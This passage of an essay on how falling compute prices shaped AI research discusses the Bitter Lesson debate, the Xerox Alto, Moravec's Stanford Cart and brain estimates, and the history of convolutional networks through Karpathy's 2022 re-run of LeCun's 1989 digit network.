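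The most doubtful assumption is that nobody learns anything by starting. Gottbrath and colleagues treat N as known and fixed, but the comments in a sample program for the Frink programming language, which does the same calculation, recommend waiting only if "you've got your algorithm optimized". Researchers usually find out from early runs that the method has a bug, or that a version needing less compute works as well. The ten-year job would drop below the 26-month threshold if its compute fell by a factor of only 4.6. On ImageNet, better algorithms reduced compute by that much in about three years.

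Even the ten-year job should start now if its speed is limited by fetching numbers from memory, because memory bandwidth per dollar has grown so slowly that tc is about 13 years.

Gottbrath and colleagues conclude that researchers should always choose problems that take tc, or 26 months, on the machines of the day. But 26 months is a large part of a doctorate, and very few people would let one computation run that long. Under the formula, starting at once is therefore best for nearly every job an individual would consider.

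### Methods that improve with compute

Waiting also does no good if the researcher has nothing worth running when the better machine arrives. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning (training programs by reward), thinks much AI research has ended up in this position. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. He attributed this to the falling cost of compute. Researchers mostly work as if the amount of compute were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But "over a slightly longer time than a typical research project", he wrote, far more compute becomes available.

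He gave four examples. In chess, a program using deep search, which examines huge numbers of possible continuations, beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge of the game to avoid search, but their work proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search at scale. Go programs also learned to estimate who was likely to win from a given position by playing against themselves.

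His speech example starts with a competition that DARPA, the American military research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Some teams built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of unseen states and estimate the probabilities from recordings. These statistical methods needed much more computation, and they won. Deep learning later used even less human knowledge and even more computation. In computer vision, researchers had looked for edges, simple shapes such as cylinders, or hand-designed descriptions of image patches. Modern networks use none of these and build in little more than convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image.

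Sutton saw the same pattern in all four cases. Building knowledge into a system always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off, and a method based on search or learning eventually overtakes the system. He recommended building in only methods for discovering things, not what people have already discovered.

Sutton's claim about timing may not hold for someone with a modest budget. By the end of a four-year project, a flat budget buys about six times as much compute at Schmidhuber's rate and three times as much at the rate Epoch AI found across 470 GPUs. Either increase is useful, but hardly the "massively more computation" Sutton describes. He also concedes that hand-built knowledge works in the short term, which may be all that a three-year contract covers.

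His evidence is also selective. All four examples are successes, and he lists no general methods that failed despite receiving more compute. So even if the winning methods are usually general, a researcher can't use the essay to estimate how likely a given general method is to succeed.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week with *A Better Lesson*, which argued that the successes Sutton describes had moved the human effort elsewhere. Convolution, for example, builds in the human knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks thought that making a network learn this from scratch would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the network's structure, design its training and label the examples. Networks still lacked some useful knowledge, too. One network for self-driving cars read a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph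 speed limit sign, a mistake no person would make, because people know that stop signs are red.

Brooks was right about convolution, and Sutton partly concedes this by listing it among the few things that survived. Their disagreement is partly about degree. The rule that an object can appear anywhere in the frame holds for nearly all photographs and leaves the network free to learn what objects look like, whereas a rule that cars consist of certain shapes fails on unusual cars. One commenter on Brooks's post made a similar distinction, writing that the trick is to encode knowledge that rules out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones, and it isn't obvious how to do that.

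Brooks also objected that some computer architects put the doubling time of computation on a single chip at 20 years, up from one, and that self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for computing, while a brain uses 20. The speed prediction has held up poorly, as the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs has had an average doubling time of under 18 months. Part of that gain came from circuits specialised for neural networks, as Brooks expected. He also expected each new problem to need new hardware, but GPUs have stayed useful for most kinds of network.

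His stronger argument was that training at scale had become too expensive for individuals and even for large university departments. For a researcher with a small budget, this is the most important objection. Sutton could be right about which methods win, and the gains could still go to whoever can pay for the largest run.

Later evidence mostly supports the direction of Sutton's argument. The Wikipedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study of twenty years of papers from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, which found strong adherence to Sutton's principles. This shows what researchers chose to work on, but is weak evidence that they were right. The article also cites a more direct test in reinforcement learning, where general techniques for stabilizing neural-network training clearly outperformed techniques designed specifically for that field across a variety of simulated environments.

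Sutton has since questioned whether large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, are an example of his lesson. In a 2025 podcast interview, he said that they use enormous amounts of computation but also absorb a great deal of human knowledge from text people wrote. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. The economist Brad DeLong reposted the essay that September in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (DeLong, 2025). He accepted that scale keeps winning but raised two questions that still have no good answer: which problems don't suit search and learning, and what to do about them.

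A researcher can at least test a particular method with little extra compute. Running it at 1, 10 and 100 units takes 111 units in total, only 11% more than the largest run alone. If the results keep improving with each step, the method may be worth keeping until the same money buys ten times as much compute. If they level off after the first step, cheaper hardware probably won't help.

### Buying the future early: the Xerox Alto

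Some researchers have paid for expensive machines rather than wait for prices to fall. In 1973 a small group at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) built the Alto, a computer for one person, when many people typically shared one machine. It had a mouse and a screen that could display a full page of text and images. The group knew the Alto was too expensive to sell.

The Alto's designers deliberately started early. One of them, Butler Lampson, recalled in *Personal Distributed Computing* (1988) that the group thought researchers should forecast the hardware and begin work on a new kind of system five to ten years before it could become a product. He estimated that the Alto would have cost $40,000 as a commercial machine in 1974. By 1984, a personal computer with four times the memory and disk storage, though half the display, cost about $3,500.

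He later showed the longer trend in a slide presentation. The first four columns below come from Lampson (2006), *The Alto and Ethernet System*, and the last is price divided by speed, not adjusted for inflation.

| Machine | Price | Speed (MIPS) | Memory | Price per MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alto, 1974 | $40,000 | 0.3 | 0.1 MB | $133,000 |
| Macintosh, 1984 | $3,000 | 1 | 0.5 MB | $3,000 |
| PC, 1995 | $3,000 | 50 | 16 MB | $60 |
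| PC, 2006 | $1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 MB | $0.50 |

Consumer prices roughly quadrupled between 1974 and 2006, so a constant dollar bought about a million times as many instructions per second in 2006 as in 1974. That is a tenfold gain every 5.3 years, very close to Schmidhuber's claim. The starting price is hypothetical, though, and using the $12,000 that Lampson says each Alto cost to make gives a tenfold gain every 5.8 years.

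Money for the Alto came from Alan Kay, a PARC researcher who wanted a portable computer for children, which he called the Dynabook. He had about $230,000 set aside for other equipment. In *The Early History of Smalltalk*, Kay (1993) recalled that Lampson and the engineer Chuck Thacker asked him in September 1972 whether he had any money, and offered to build his "little machine". A manager who might have objected was away. Thacker started in late November, partly to win a bet that he could build a whole computer in three months, and the first Alto worked in early April. Kay's money paid for 15 of the 30 machines he had planned. In his memo *Why Alto*, Lampson argued for building 10 to 30 copies, for reasons that went well beyond Kay's work with children. Xerox eventually made about 2,000.

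Estimates of the cost per machine in modern money range from about $70,000 to $125,000, a great deal to spend on one person's computer. Kay's $230,000 for 15 machines comes to about $15,000 each, or roughly $85,000 in 2017 dollars. Kay (2017) gave about $125,000 in *How to invent the future (part 1)*, a lecture to startup founders. Insurance Thought Leadership's *7 Steps for Inventing the Future*, by a long-time associate of Kay's, gives about $70,000, close to Lampson's manufacturing cost after inflation.

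PARC got years of software development in return. Lampson wrote that the group was confident Xerox could sell such a machine at an affordable price "before we could figure out what to do with it". By 1974 the group had a word processor that showed text on the screen as it would look on paper, a direct ancestor of Microsoft Word. When personal computers became affordable in the 1980s, much of the software that used them well derived from the Alto. In 1992 Kay wrote the introduction to his history on a five-pound notebook computer with overlapping windows, close to the machine he had wanted. He noted that it sold for under $700 by the end of the year. Kay (2002), in the mailing-list thread *Smalltalk-72*, said this was the discount price of a year-old Apple PowerBook.

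The group's forecasts were sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic. In 1972 Lampson predicted that within five years a computer about as powerful as a large IBM mainframe, the 360/65, might cost $500 to make. The 1984 Macintosh still sold for several times that. But the designers gave the Alto too little room for memory because they hadn't understood how quickly memory chips would improve or how long people would use the machine. Thacker called this "a fairly serious error" in a companion paper, also called *Personal Distributed Computing*.

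AI was one of the Alto's failures. Lampson reported that PARC spent ten years applying ideas from language understanding and expert systems (programs that follow rules taken from human specialists) to office work, but produced nothing useful enough to justify how large and slow the programs were. A full system for Lisp, the main AI programming language at the time, was too big for the Alto and succeeded later on larger machines. So even a computer about ten years ahead of the market was too small for the AI software of its day. The group also overlooked the spreadsheet, because a research laboratory had almost no use for one.

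Using advanced computers early worked better than selling them early. In 1981, Xerox released the Star, an office system based on the Alto. Lampson considered it ten years ahead of its time, but a workstation cost $20,000 to $25,000 in total, and Xerox sold only 25,000 of them.

Based on this experience, Kay advises researchers to imagine what people would find it ridiculous not to have in 30 years, work back to a version 10 to 15 years away, and pay now for the computer that will be ordinary by then. According to the Insurance Thought Leadership article, this costs 10 to 20 times as much. That is plausible for ten years if compute per dollar improves as slowly as it did for Epoch AI's 470 GPUs, a factor of 17 over the decade. At Schmidhuber's rate, the factor is 100 for ten years and 1,000 for fifteen.

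A researcher who wants the computing power of 2036's 1,000 dollar machine today would have to pay between 17,000 and 100,000 dollars. Renting costs less up front. At the median advertised price in October 2026, 1,000 dollars rents eight H100s for 35 hours, while buying them would cost about 200,000 dollars. But 35 hours is only enough for one experiment, whereas PARC's researchers used their Altos every day for years.

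## Hans Moravec's robots and thirty years on slow machines

The PARC group could buy its future computer early. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford and then Carnegie Mellon University, thought he needed a machine about a million times faster than his own, which nobody could sell him. He expected one to become available as prices fell. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in 1974 he charted the price of a transistor, which had fallen from 100 dollars in 1950 to 1 dollar in 1960 and 1 cent in 1970. A hundredfold fall per decade is tenfold every five years, the rate Schmidhuber now gives for compute. Computing kept getting cheaper, but the computers Moravec worked on hardly got faster until 1990.

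### The Stanford Cart

The Cart was a wheeled platform with a TV camera and a radio link to a mainframe. According to Moravec's doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), engineers at Stanford built it in the early 1960s under a NASA contract, to study how people on Earth might steer a rover on the Moon. From 1974 to 1979, Moravec wrote a program that steered the Cart using only the camera's pictures.

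*The Stanford Cart and the CMU Rover* (Moravec, 1990), a reprint of a paper finished in 1983, explains how the Cart measured distance. At each stop the camera slid along a 52 cm track and took nine pictures. One routine picked about 30 distinctive patches in the middle picture. It scored each small window by measuring how much the brightness changed between neighbouring pixels in four directions and taking the smallest of the four results. A blank wall scores low in every direction and a straight edge scores low along its own length, so the chosen patches were mostly corners. A second routine searched for the same patches in the other eight pictures. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones when a camera moves sideways, so the shift gives the distance. The program combined the estimates from all 36 pairs of pictures so that a few false matches did little harm.

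The program then treated the obstacles as circles on the floor, computed a short path between them, drove the Cart about 75 cm and started again. It also had to use the new pictures to work out how far the Cart had moved, because the motors followed commands only to within about 20%.

All this took 10 to 15 minutes per metre on a DEC KL-10 mainframe with few other users. A 20-metre obstacle course took about five hours. Carnegie Mellon University's *Progress in Robot Spatial Awareness* rates the KL-10 at 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) with 500 kilobytes of memory, and Moravec elsewhere says 1.5 MIPS. An article from AFCEA, a military electronics association, says the early robots ran on a 50 MIPS mainframe, which is almost certainly a mistake. At 1 MIPS, 15 minutes of computing per metre is 900 million instructions.

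Moravec filmed three full runs. Two indoor runs went almost perfectly, though he had to stop one before the end because the battery was running down and other people were using the mainframe. Outdoors, the Cart drove into a large cardboard icosahedron. The slow computer caused some of the outdoor errors, because shadows moved by up to half a metre between stops and the program was using their edges as landmarks. But Moravec traced other errors to what he later called a trivial bug. When he fixed it and replayed the stored outdoor pictures, nearly all the errors in the Cart's estimated position went away. Poor electronics also slowed the Cart. Digitising the pictures took a third of each 15 minutes, because the equipment dropped so many lines that the program had to take 30 raw images to make one good one.

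### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimates that computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to an AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. Laboratories used nearly all of the gain to buy cheaper machines. The table draws on that paper and his web summary of a book chapter, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998).

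| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | Large mainframes, PDP-6 | A few million to 10 million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | 1 million dollars | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | 100,000 dollars | 1 MIPS |
| Late 1980s | Sun-3 workstation | 10,000 dollars | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Cheap personal computer | 1,000 dollars | 1 MIPS |
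| 1998 | Personal computer | A few thousand dollars | 500 MIPS |

The 100,000-fold figure is roughly right. Moravec has compute per dollar doubling every two years until 1980 and every 18 months in the 1980s, which multiplies it by about 1,000 and then by about 100. The price column shows a 10,000-fold fall, from 10 million dollars to 1,000, or about 40,000-fold in real terms, since US consumer prices roughly quadrupled over the same years. Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, gives average growth of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, which would mean a gain of about 500,000-fold over thirty years, but he found slower growth in the 1960s and 1970s, which reduces the gain to roughly 70,000-fold.

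A researcher who had spent the same real sum on each new computer would have had 70,000 to 100,000 times as much compute in 1990 as in 1960. Even without adjusting for inflation, the million dollars that a laboratory paid for a machine in the 1970s would have bought about 1,000 MIPS at the 1990 price, if the work could run on many computers at once. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *AI's Sudden Boil*, AI programs reached 1,000 MIPS in 2000. By this estimate, shrinking budgets per machine delayed Moravec by about ten years.

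AI researchers stayed on slow machines mostly for financial reasons. American military funding for AI declined sharply as the Vietnam War ended, and by the time it recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, there were many more research groups. Moravec (2003), in *Robots, After All*, describes how computers shared by a department gave way to project computers and then to one on each desk. Further gains went into faster machines only after everybody had a computer.

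Calling this a standstill is slightly unfair. Someone sharing a 1 MIPS mainframe with thirty colleagues got about a thirtieth of it, so a private 1 MIPS workstation was a large improvement for most people. But it did not help robots, which have to finish their calculations before they can move.

Some researchers also thought that they had enough compute. John McCarthy, Moravec's doctoral adviser, doubted his student's argument in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976). In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), McCarthy wrote that existing ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and that existing computers could probably reach it if programmed well enough. By Moravec's own estimates, a KL-10 could fully process a million-pixel picture in 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. McCarthy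 argued that if vision needed only brute force, Moravec could demonstrate it on one picture overnight.

A slow computer can still do a job once, as Moravec's Cart demonstrated. But a program rarely works on the first run, and at five hours a run Moravec could test few changes. He later wrote that "research careers are too short, and computer memories too small" for much more elaborate experiments.

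Special hardware seldom got around the problem. In his replies to critics in Hanson (1998), *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Moravec said that robotics groups kept trying to build cheap supercomputers for vision, but these took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running his mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors, but never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation.

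### Robots that kept up with the world

In the 1980s Moravec's laboratory developed a method that needed far more memory and arithmetic than the Cart's. It divided the surroundings into a grid of cells and, with every sensor reading, updated the evidence that each cell was empty or occupied. A single sonar echo is unreliable, but combining hundreds of them produces a good map. In 1993 a program by Barry Brummitt used a grid like this to map 150 metres of corridor while a workstation controlled the robot.

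Those maps were two-dimensional. Three-dimensional maps hold about a thousand times as much data, and Moravec thought they were out of reach until 1992, when his group found ways to cut the computation a hundredfold. By 1996 the group had a program that mapped a room from pairs of camera images. On a 1,000 MIPS computer it could process more than one pair a second, fast enough for a robot moving slowly indoors. At 1 MIPS the same program would have needed up to 17 minutes per pair, and without the 1992 improvements, more than a day. Faster hardware contributed more to the speedup than better algorithms did.

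Carnegie Mellon compared the Cart's map with one from 2000, each made from about 20 sets of stereo images. The Cart's map contained a few dozen points. The later map had eight million cells, each about 2 cm across, of which about 100,000 were occupied. The program that made it ran on a 1,000 MIPS Macintosh with 500 megabytes of memory. Speed and memory had both grown a thousandfold in twenty years.

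Moravec did this on modest funding. He requested 970,000 dollars in total in his DARPA proposal, *Robust Navigation by Probabilistic Volumetric Sensing* (Moravec, 1998). He gives 500 dollars an hour as the minimum price of supercomputer time, so that sum would have bought under 2,000 hours, with nothing left for staff. In February 2003, thirty years after he began his doctorate, he founded Seegrid to sell carts that learn a route when a customer pushes them round a building once.

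### Chess, where the money kept coming

Moravec names a few fields that kept access to the largest computers, including oil exploration and the analysis of spy-satellite images. Most of that work was secret, but chess was public, and it brought computer companies so much free publicity that they donated time on their best machines.

In 1958 Alex Bernstein's chess program ran on an IBM 704, the biggest computer of its type, and played very badly. In the 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs built Belle, a machine with circuits laid out like a chessboard, which found all the legal moves in a position in one step. Students at Carnegie Mellon used chips based on the same idea in Deep Thought, and IBM scaled that machine up into Deep Blue. In May 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by two wins to one with three draws. It had 256 chess chips, examined 200 million positions a second,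 and looked ahead 14 half-moves on average.

Moravec rates Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS when playing chess, based on the roughly 16,000 instructions per position that a chess program uses on an ordinary computer. Deep Blue's general-purpose processors ran at only about 1,000 MIPS, so its special chips made it about 3,000 times faster. A typical AI researcher in 1997 had a little over 100 MIPS of computing power.

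Moravec estimates that the number of move sequences chess machines could explore grew ten-million-fold in forty years. That is tenfold every 5.7 years, close to what falling compute prices alone would have provided on a constant budget. Chess shows how much the trend helped a field whose sponsors kept paying for the best machines, and Sutton later used it as his first example of search outperforming human knowledge. Chess is a weaker guide to other problems, because a chess program needs no data about the outside world and can always use more speed to look further ahead.

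### The brain estimate of 1998

In his 1998 paper Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the part he could compare with a program. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection. That gives

10^6 points × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

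Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated the brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. His own measurements support a somewhat smaller ratio. The brain has 30,000 times the volume of a retina one centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, the upper limit he gives, and about 48,000 times the volume of a retina with the dimensions in his 2003 article.

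Scaling up by volume is a bigger uncertainty. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, pointed out in the peer commentary that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. By that count, Moravec's estimate is 10 to 100 times too high, yet Sandberg concluded that it was too low. His separate estimate, from the number of signals passing between groups of neurons in the cortex, was 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's. Moravec preferred volume because evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one large one. He also thought Deep Blue supported his figure. It ran at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess. Nobody has measured the fraction, so the match is weak evidence.

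Moravec's estimate had already risen twice. It was 10^12 operations a second in 1974, when he counted switching events, and 10^13 in the mid-1980s, when he scaled up from the retina by neuron count. At Schmidhuber's rate of a tenfold improvement every five years, each tenfold rise in the estimate adds five years to the wait.

Moravec expected humanlike machines to make economic sense once their "brains" cost about 1,000 dollars, and he predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. He said this followed from the rate of progress at the time, which he put in 1998 at a doubling every year. But starting from 500 MIPS, yearly doubling reaches 100 million around 2016. His date fits a doubling time of about 18 months much better. The extra time mattered because growth turned out to be slower than yearly doubling, which would have reached 33 million MIPS by 2014. The data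 that AI Impacts reports show about 630,000 MIPS per 1,000 dollars that year.

### More compute or more researchers

The economist Robin Hanson asked in the commentary whether Moravec's argument meant that the field should fire most of its researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec answered with a small model in which a researcher and a workstation each cost 100,000 dollars a year, the workstation provides 100 MIPS, and the price of compute halves every year. A thousand researchers would then each have human-level hardware in year 20. If the field fired all but ten and gave them the others' computers, each would have a hundred times the computing power, but they would have human-level hardware only six years sooner, in year 14. Moravec argued that many contributions depend on luck and that "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets", so he doubted that ten people could make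 all the necessary discoveries in that time.

Hanson replied that, if workers' productivity did not depend on how many of them there were, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap. This repeats the argument for waiting, and it fails for the same reason, which is that people learn by working. Moravec concluded that he should spend his own time "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020" and leave the crash programme to others, because the compute available grows only in proportion to the money spent but exponentially with time.

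Hanson's other objection has held up better. He argued that Moravec's examples of progress that followed computer speed, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they saw them as limited by compute. Those researchers worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. Wlodzislaw Duch, another commentator, noted that Japan's Fifth Generation project had promised enormous numbers of logical inferences per second and achieved little.

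### The forecast from 2026

The hardware has arrived roughly as Moravec predicted. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers launched in January 2025, has a peak speed of about 105 trillion 32-bit FLOP/s, just above his 10^14. Its list price was 1,999 dollars, or about 1,000 in 1998 dollars. The comparison slightly overstates his accuracy, because the card needs a computer around it and reaches its peak speed only when it does the same operation on many numbers at once. If Sandberg's higher estimate is right, hardware at this price is still 100 times too slow, and closing the gap would take another ten years at Schmidhuber's rate or 16 at the rate of Epoch AI's 470 GPUs.

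Memory is much further behind. Moravec thought the brain stored the equivalent of 100 million megabytes, and he expected computers to have about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, as they always had. The card has 32 gigabytes, about 1/3,000 of his figure for the brain.

His forecasts for robots did worse. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) predicted that a thousandfold increase in computer power over the next decade would make possible machines with the senses and movement of a reptile. The increase came on time, but in 1998 Moravec was expecting lizard-like robots by 2010. In 2003 he moved the date again, writing that by 2020 there might be robots as big as people, with 10,000 MIPS, that could do almost any simple chore. By AI Impacts' figures, $1,000 already bought about sixty times that much compute in 2014, but no company was selling such a robot in 2020. The smaller product he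 described in 2003, a vacuum cleaner that learns its way around a home and returns to a dock to recharge, is now common.

Reliability was part of the difficulty, as Moravec knew from selling robots to industry. Customers routinely rejected a machine that got lost or stuck after a month of flawless work, while one that had run for six months "earned a sick day". The Cart got lost about every 20 metres. Faster computers made much better maps possible, but a robot that handles objects in a stranger's kitchen also has to cope with thousands of situations its designers never tested, and cheaper compute doesn't give it experience of those situations.

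## Convolutional networks, from 1979 to 2012

Moravec's Cart found corners with a formula he had written himself, whereas a convolutional network learns its own detectors from examples. Convolutional networks were the standard way to make computers recognise images for most of the decade after 2012, but Kunihiko Fukushima had published the basic design in 1979. Cheaper compute explains most of that delay for photographs, but much less of it for handwritten digits, which convolutional networks could already read well in 1989.

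### Filters and shared weights

An ordinary layer gives every link between an input and an output its own weight. This is wasteful for images, because the network has to learn what an edge looks like separately in every part of the picture.

A convolutional layer uses a filter, a small grid of weights, often 5 by 5. The computer lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the matching weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a non-linear function. Then it moves the filter one pixel and repeats the calculation with the same weights. The results form a new grid called a feature map, with large values wherever the image contains the pattern the filter detects.

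A 3 by 3 filter with −1 in each cell of the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right detects vertical edges. Multiplying each weight by the pixel beneath it and adding the products gives 0 on an evenly lit patch, and 3 on a patch with black pixels (0) on the left and white pixels (1) on the right. Gradient descent can find these weights, so nobody has to choose them by hand.

Most convolutional networks also shrink the feature maps between layers, for instance by keeping only the average or largest value in each 2 by 2 block. This step, called pooling, makes the output less sensitive to small shifts in the image. Later filters work on the shrunken maps, so they cover more of the picture and can combine edges into corners and corners into whole shapes.

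One of the 1989 digit networks had an input grid of 28 by 28 pixels and a first layer of four feature maps, each 24 by 24. Linking every pixel to every cell in those maps would take 1.8 million weights. With 5 by 5 filters there are only about 60,000 links, and because all the cells in a map share one filter, the layer has just 104 weights to learn. With fewer weights, the network needs fewer training examples, and the small filters cut the arithmetic about thirtyfold. Each filter weight is still used in 576 multiplications per image, so the computer fetches few weights and does a lot of arithmetic with each, which later suited GPUs very well.

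### Fukushima's neocognitron

Fukushima worked at the research laboratories of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, and wanted to understand how the brain recognises shapes. His earlier network, the cognitron, treated the same pattern in two positions as two different patterns. To solve this, he borrowed a model of the visual cortex from the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, in which cells that respond to a line in one exact place feed other cells that respond to it anywhere nearby. He published short reports on the new network in 1979, followed by *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980).

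The neocognitron alternates layers of learned filters with pooling layers whose weights never change. It has three pairs of these layers, an input of 16 by 16 pixels and 24 feature maps in every layer, for a total of about 11,300 cells and 29,400 adjustable weights. Each filter cell ends its calculation by replacing negative values with zero and leaving positive values unchanged. Researchers now call this function a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

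The network learned without labels. Whenever Fukushima showed it a pattern, the program found the filter cell that responded most strongly in each small area of the image. It strengthened that cell's weights in proportion to the inputs that had excited it, then copied the change to every other cell in the same map. Over many patterns, each map came to specialise in one feature.

In the main experiment, Fukushima showed the network the digits 0 to 4, 20 times each, at random positions. Afterwards each digit excited a single output cell, which also responded to shifted, distorted and noisy versions. The network could also tell apart X, Y, T and Z, which share many strokes. It learned all ten digits, but only if he set its parameters carefully and presented the patterns skilfully. Small changes to either badly affected the result.

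Fukushima thought that more feature maps would solve this problem, but his computer didn't have enough memory for them. Doubling the maps to 48 would have roughly quadrupled the weights to 117,000, because every map in one layer connects to every map in the next. At four bytes each, the weights would have taken up nearly half a megabyte, about the whole memory of the mainframe that drove Moravec's Cart. Speed probably mattered less. Passing one pattern through the network takes about 1.2 million multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition), so all 100 presentations would have taken a few minutes at a million multiply-adds a second. Fukushima doesn't report the training time or name the computer.

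More memory would probably have got him ten reliable digits, but I doubt it would have produced a practical reader of strangers' handwriting.

 The learning rule finds features that occur often, whether or not they help to tell a 4 from a 9.

### Reading zip codes at Bell Labs

Yann LeCun joined AT&T's Bell Laboratories in late 1988 and trained convolutional networks by backpropagation to read handwritten zip codes. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes the best-known of these networks, which had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 greyscale images of 16 by 16 pixels. The 23 passes through the images took three days on a SUN-4/260 workstation. The network then misread 102 of 2,007 new digits, or 5%.

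The same group published a second network that year in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989). They took their digits from mail that passed through the Buffalo post office and added 3,349 printed ones. They removed unneeded weights from an earlier design, leaving 2,578 weights. Training took 30 passes through the data and again about three days, this time on a SPARCstation 1. The error rate was 3.4% on a test set that included printed digits, and all the mistakes were on handwritten ones. Rejecting the 9% of handwritten digits that the network classified with the least certainty reduced the error rate on handwritten digits to 1%. About half of the mistakes came from faulty separation of neighbouring digits before they reached the network.

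Le Cun and colleagues called their design "reminiscent of the Neocognitron" and said the notable difference was backpropagation. Backpropagation uses labels to adjust every filter so that the network makes fewer mistakes.

Running the trained network took little computing power even then. A signal-processing chip plugged into a PC could classify more than 30 digits a second. In *Deep Learning Hardware*, the written version of a talk to chip designers, LeCun (2019) says that systems from his team were reading between 10% and 20% of all cheques in the United States by the late 1990s. By that measure, convolutional networks succeeded within about ten years of the Bell Labs work, though they did not succeed with photographs until 2012.

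### Karpathy's re-run of the 1989 experiment

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, rebuilt the 9,760-weight network in modern software and asked how much better he could have made it in 1989. Students can now repeat the exercise with Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"*, a set of notebooks on an academic computing service.

The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy used digits from MNIST, a larger public collection of handwriting. He shrank them to 16 by 16 pixels and drew 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. He also had to guess some details that the paper left out, such as which maps in one layer fed which maps in the next. His version made fewer errors than the original on the test images (82 against 102) but more on the training images (45 against 10). His results are close enough to the original's for comparing his own runs with each other, but not for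 treating small differences from the 1989 figures as progress.

He then added modern methods, starting with a different loss function and AdamW, a newer form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight. Next he randomly shifted the training images by up to one pixel, so that the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Finally he changed the non-linear function to ReLU and added dropout, which sets random values inside the network to zero during training so that it doesn't depend too much on any one of them. Separately, he tried using about seven times as much data.

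The last column below gives each run's estimated time on the SUN-4/260, scaled from the original three days in proportion to the number of images processed.

| Run | Training images | Passes | Errors out of 2,007 | Time in 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original methods | 7,291 | 23 | 82 | 3 days |
| New loss function and AdamW | 7,291 | 23 | 72 | 3 days |
| Plus shifted images | 7,291 | 60 | 43 | 8 days |
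| Plus dropout and ReLU | 7,291 | 80 | 32 | 10 to 12 days |
| Original methods, more data | 50,000 | 100 | 54 | 3 months |
| Modern methods and more data | 50,000 | Not given | 24 | Over 2 months, if 80 passes |

Better methods alone cut errors by about 60%, but Karpathy estimated that they would have made training take almost four times as long, or nearly 12 days in 1989. A patient researcher at Bell Labs could have waited that long. More data alone cut errors by a third, but the network had to process 30 times as many images. The experiment doesn't fully separate data from compute, because a larger data set is only useful to someone with enough compute to train on it.

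Methods and compute are also hard to separate. Karpathy knew in advance which methods were likely to work, and he could see the result of each change within minutes. The runs in the table would have taken about half a year in total on the SUN-4/260, not counting the ideas he tried and dropped. Discovering these methods in 1989 would have taken many more runs.

Karpathy thought he had made most of the easy improvements and that further gains would have required a bigger computer. His test also slightly favors his methods, because he judged each change on the same 2,007 digits. The difference between 32 and 24 errors could be partly luck, since both counts are so small.

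### Why the laptop was only 3,000 times faster

Karpathy's M1 MacBook Air finished the original training in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster than the three days it took in 1989. Schmidhuber's rule predicts a gain of 10^(33/5), or about 4 million times, over those 33 years, which is about 1,400 times the laptop's speedup.

Price explains much of the gap, because the rule concerns compute per dollar and the laptop was far cheaper. Fast workstations in the late 1980s cost tens of thousands of dollars, while the MacBook Air started at 999 dollars. If the Sun cost 40,000 dollars, or about 94,000 in 2022 money, compute per dollar rose by a factor of roughly 270,000, which is a tenfold gain every 6.1 years. The Sun's exact price matters little, since halving it gives 6.4 years and doubling it gives 5.8. All three figures are close to the rates in the longer price records.

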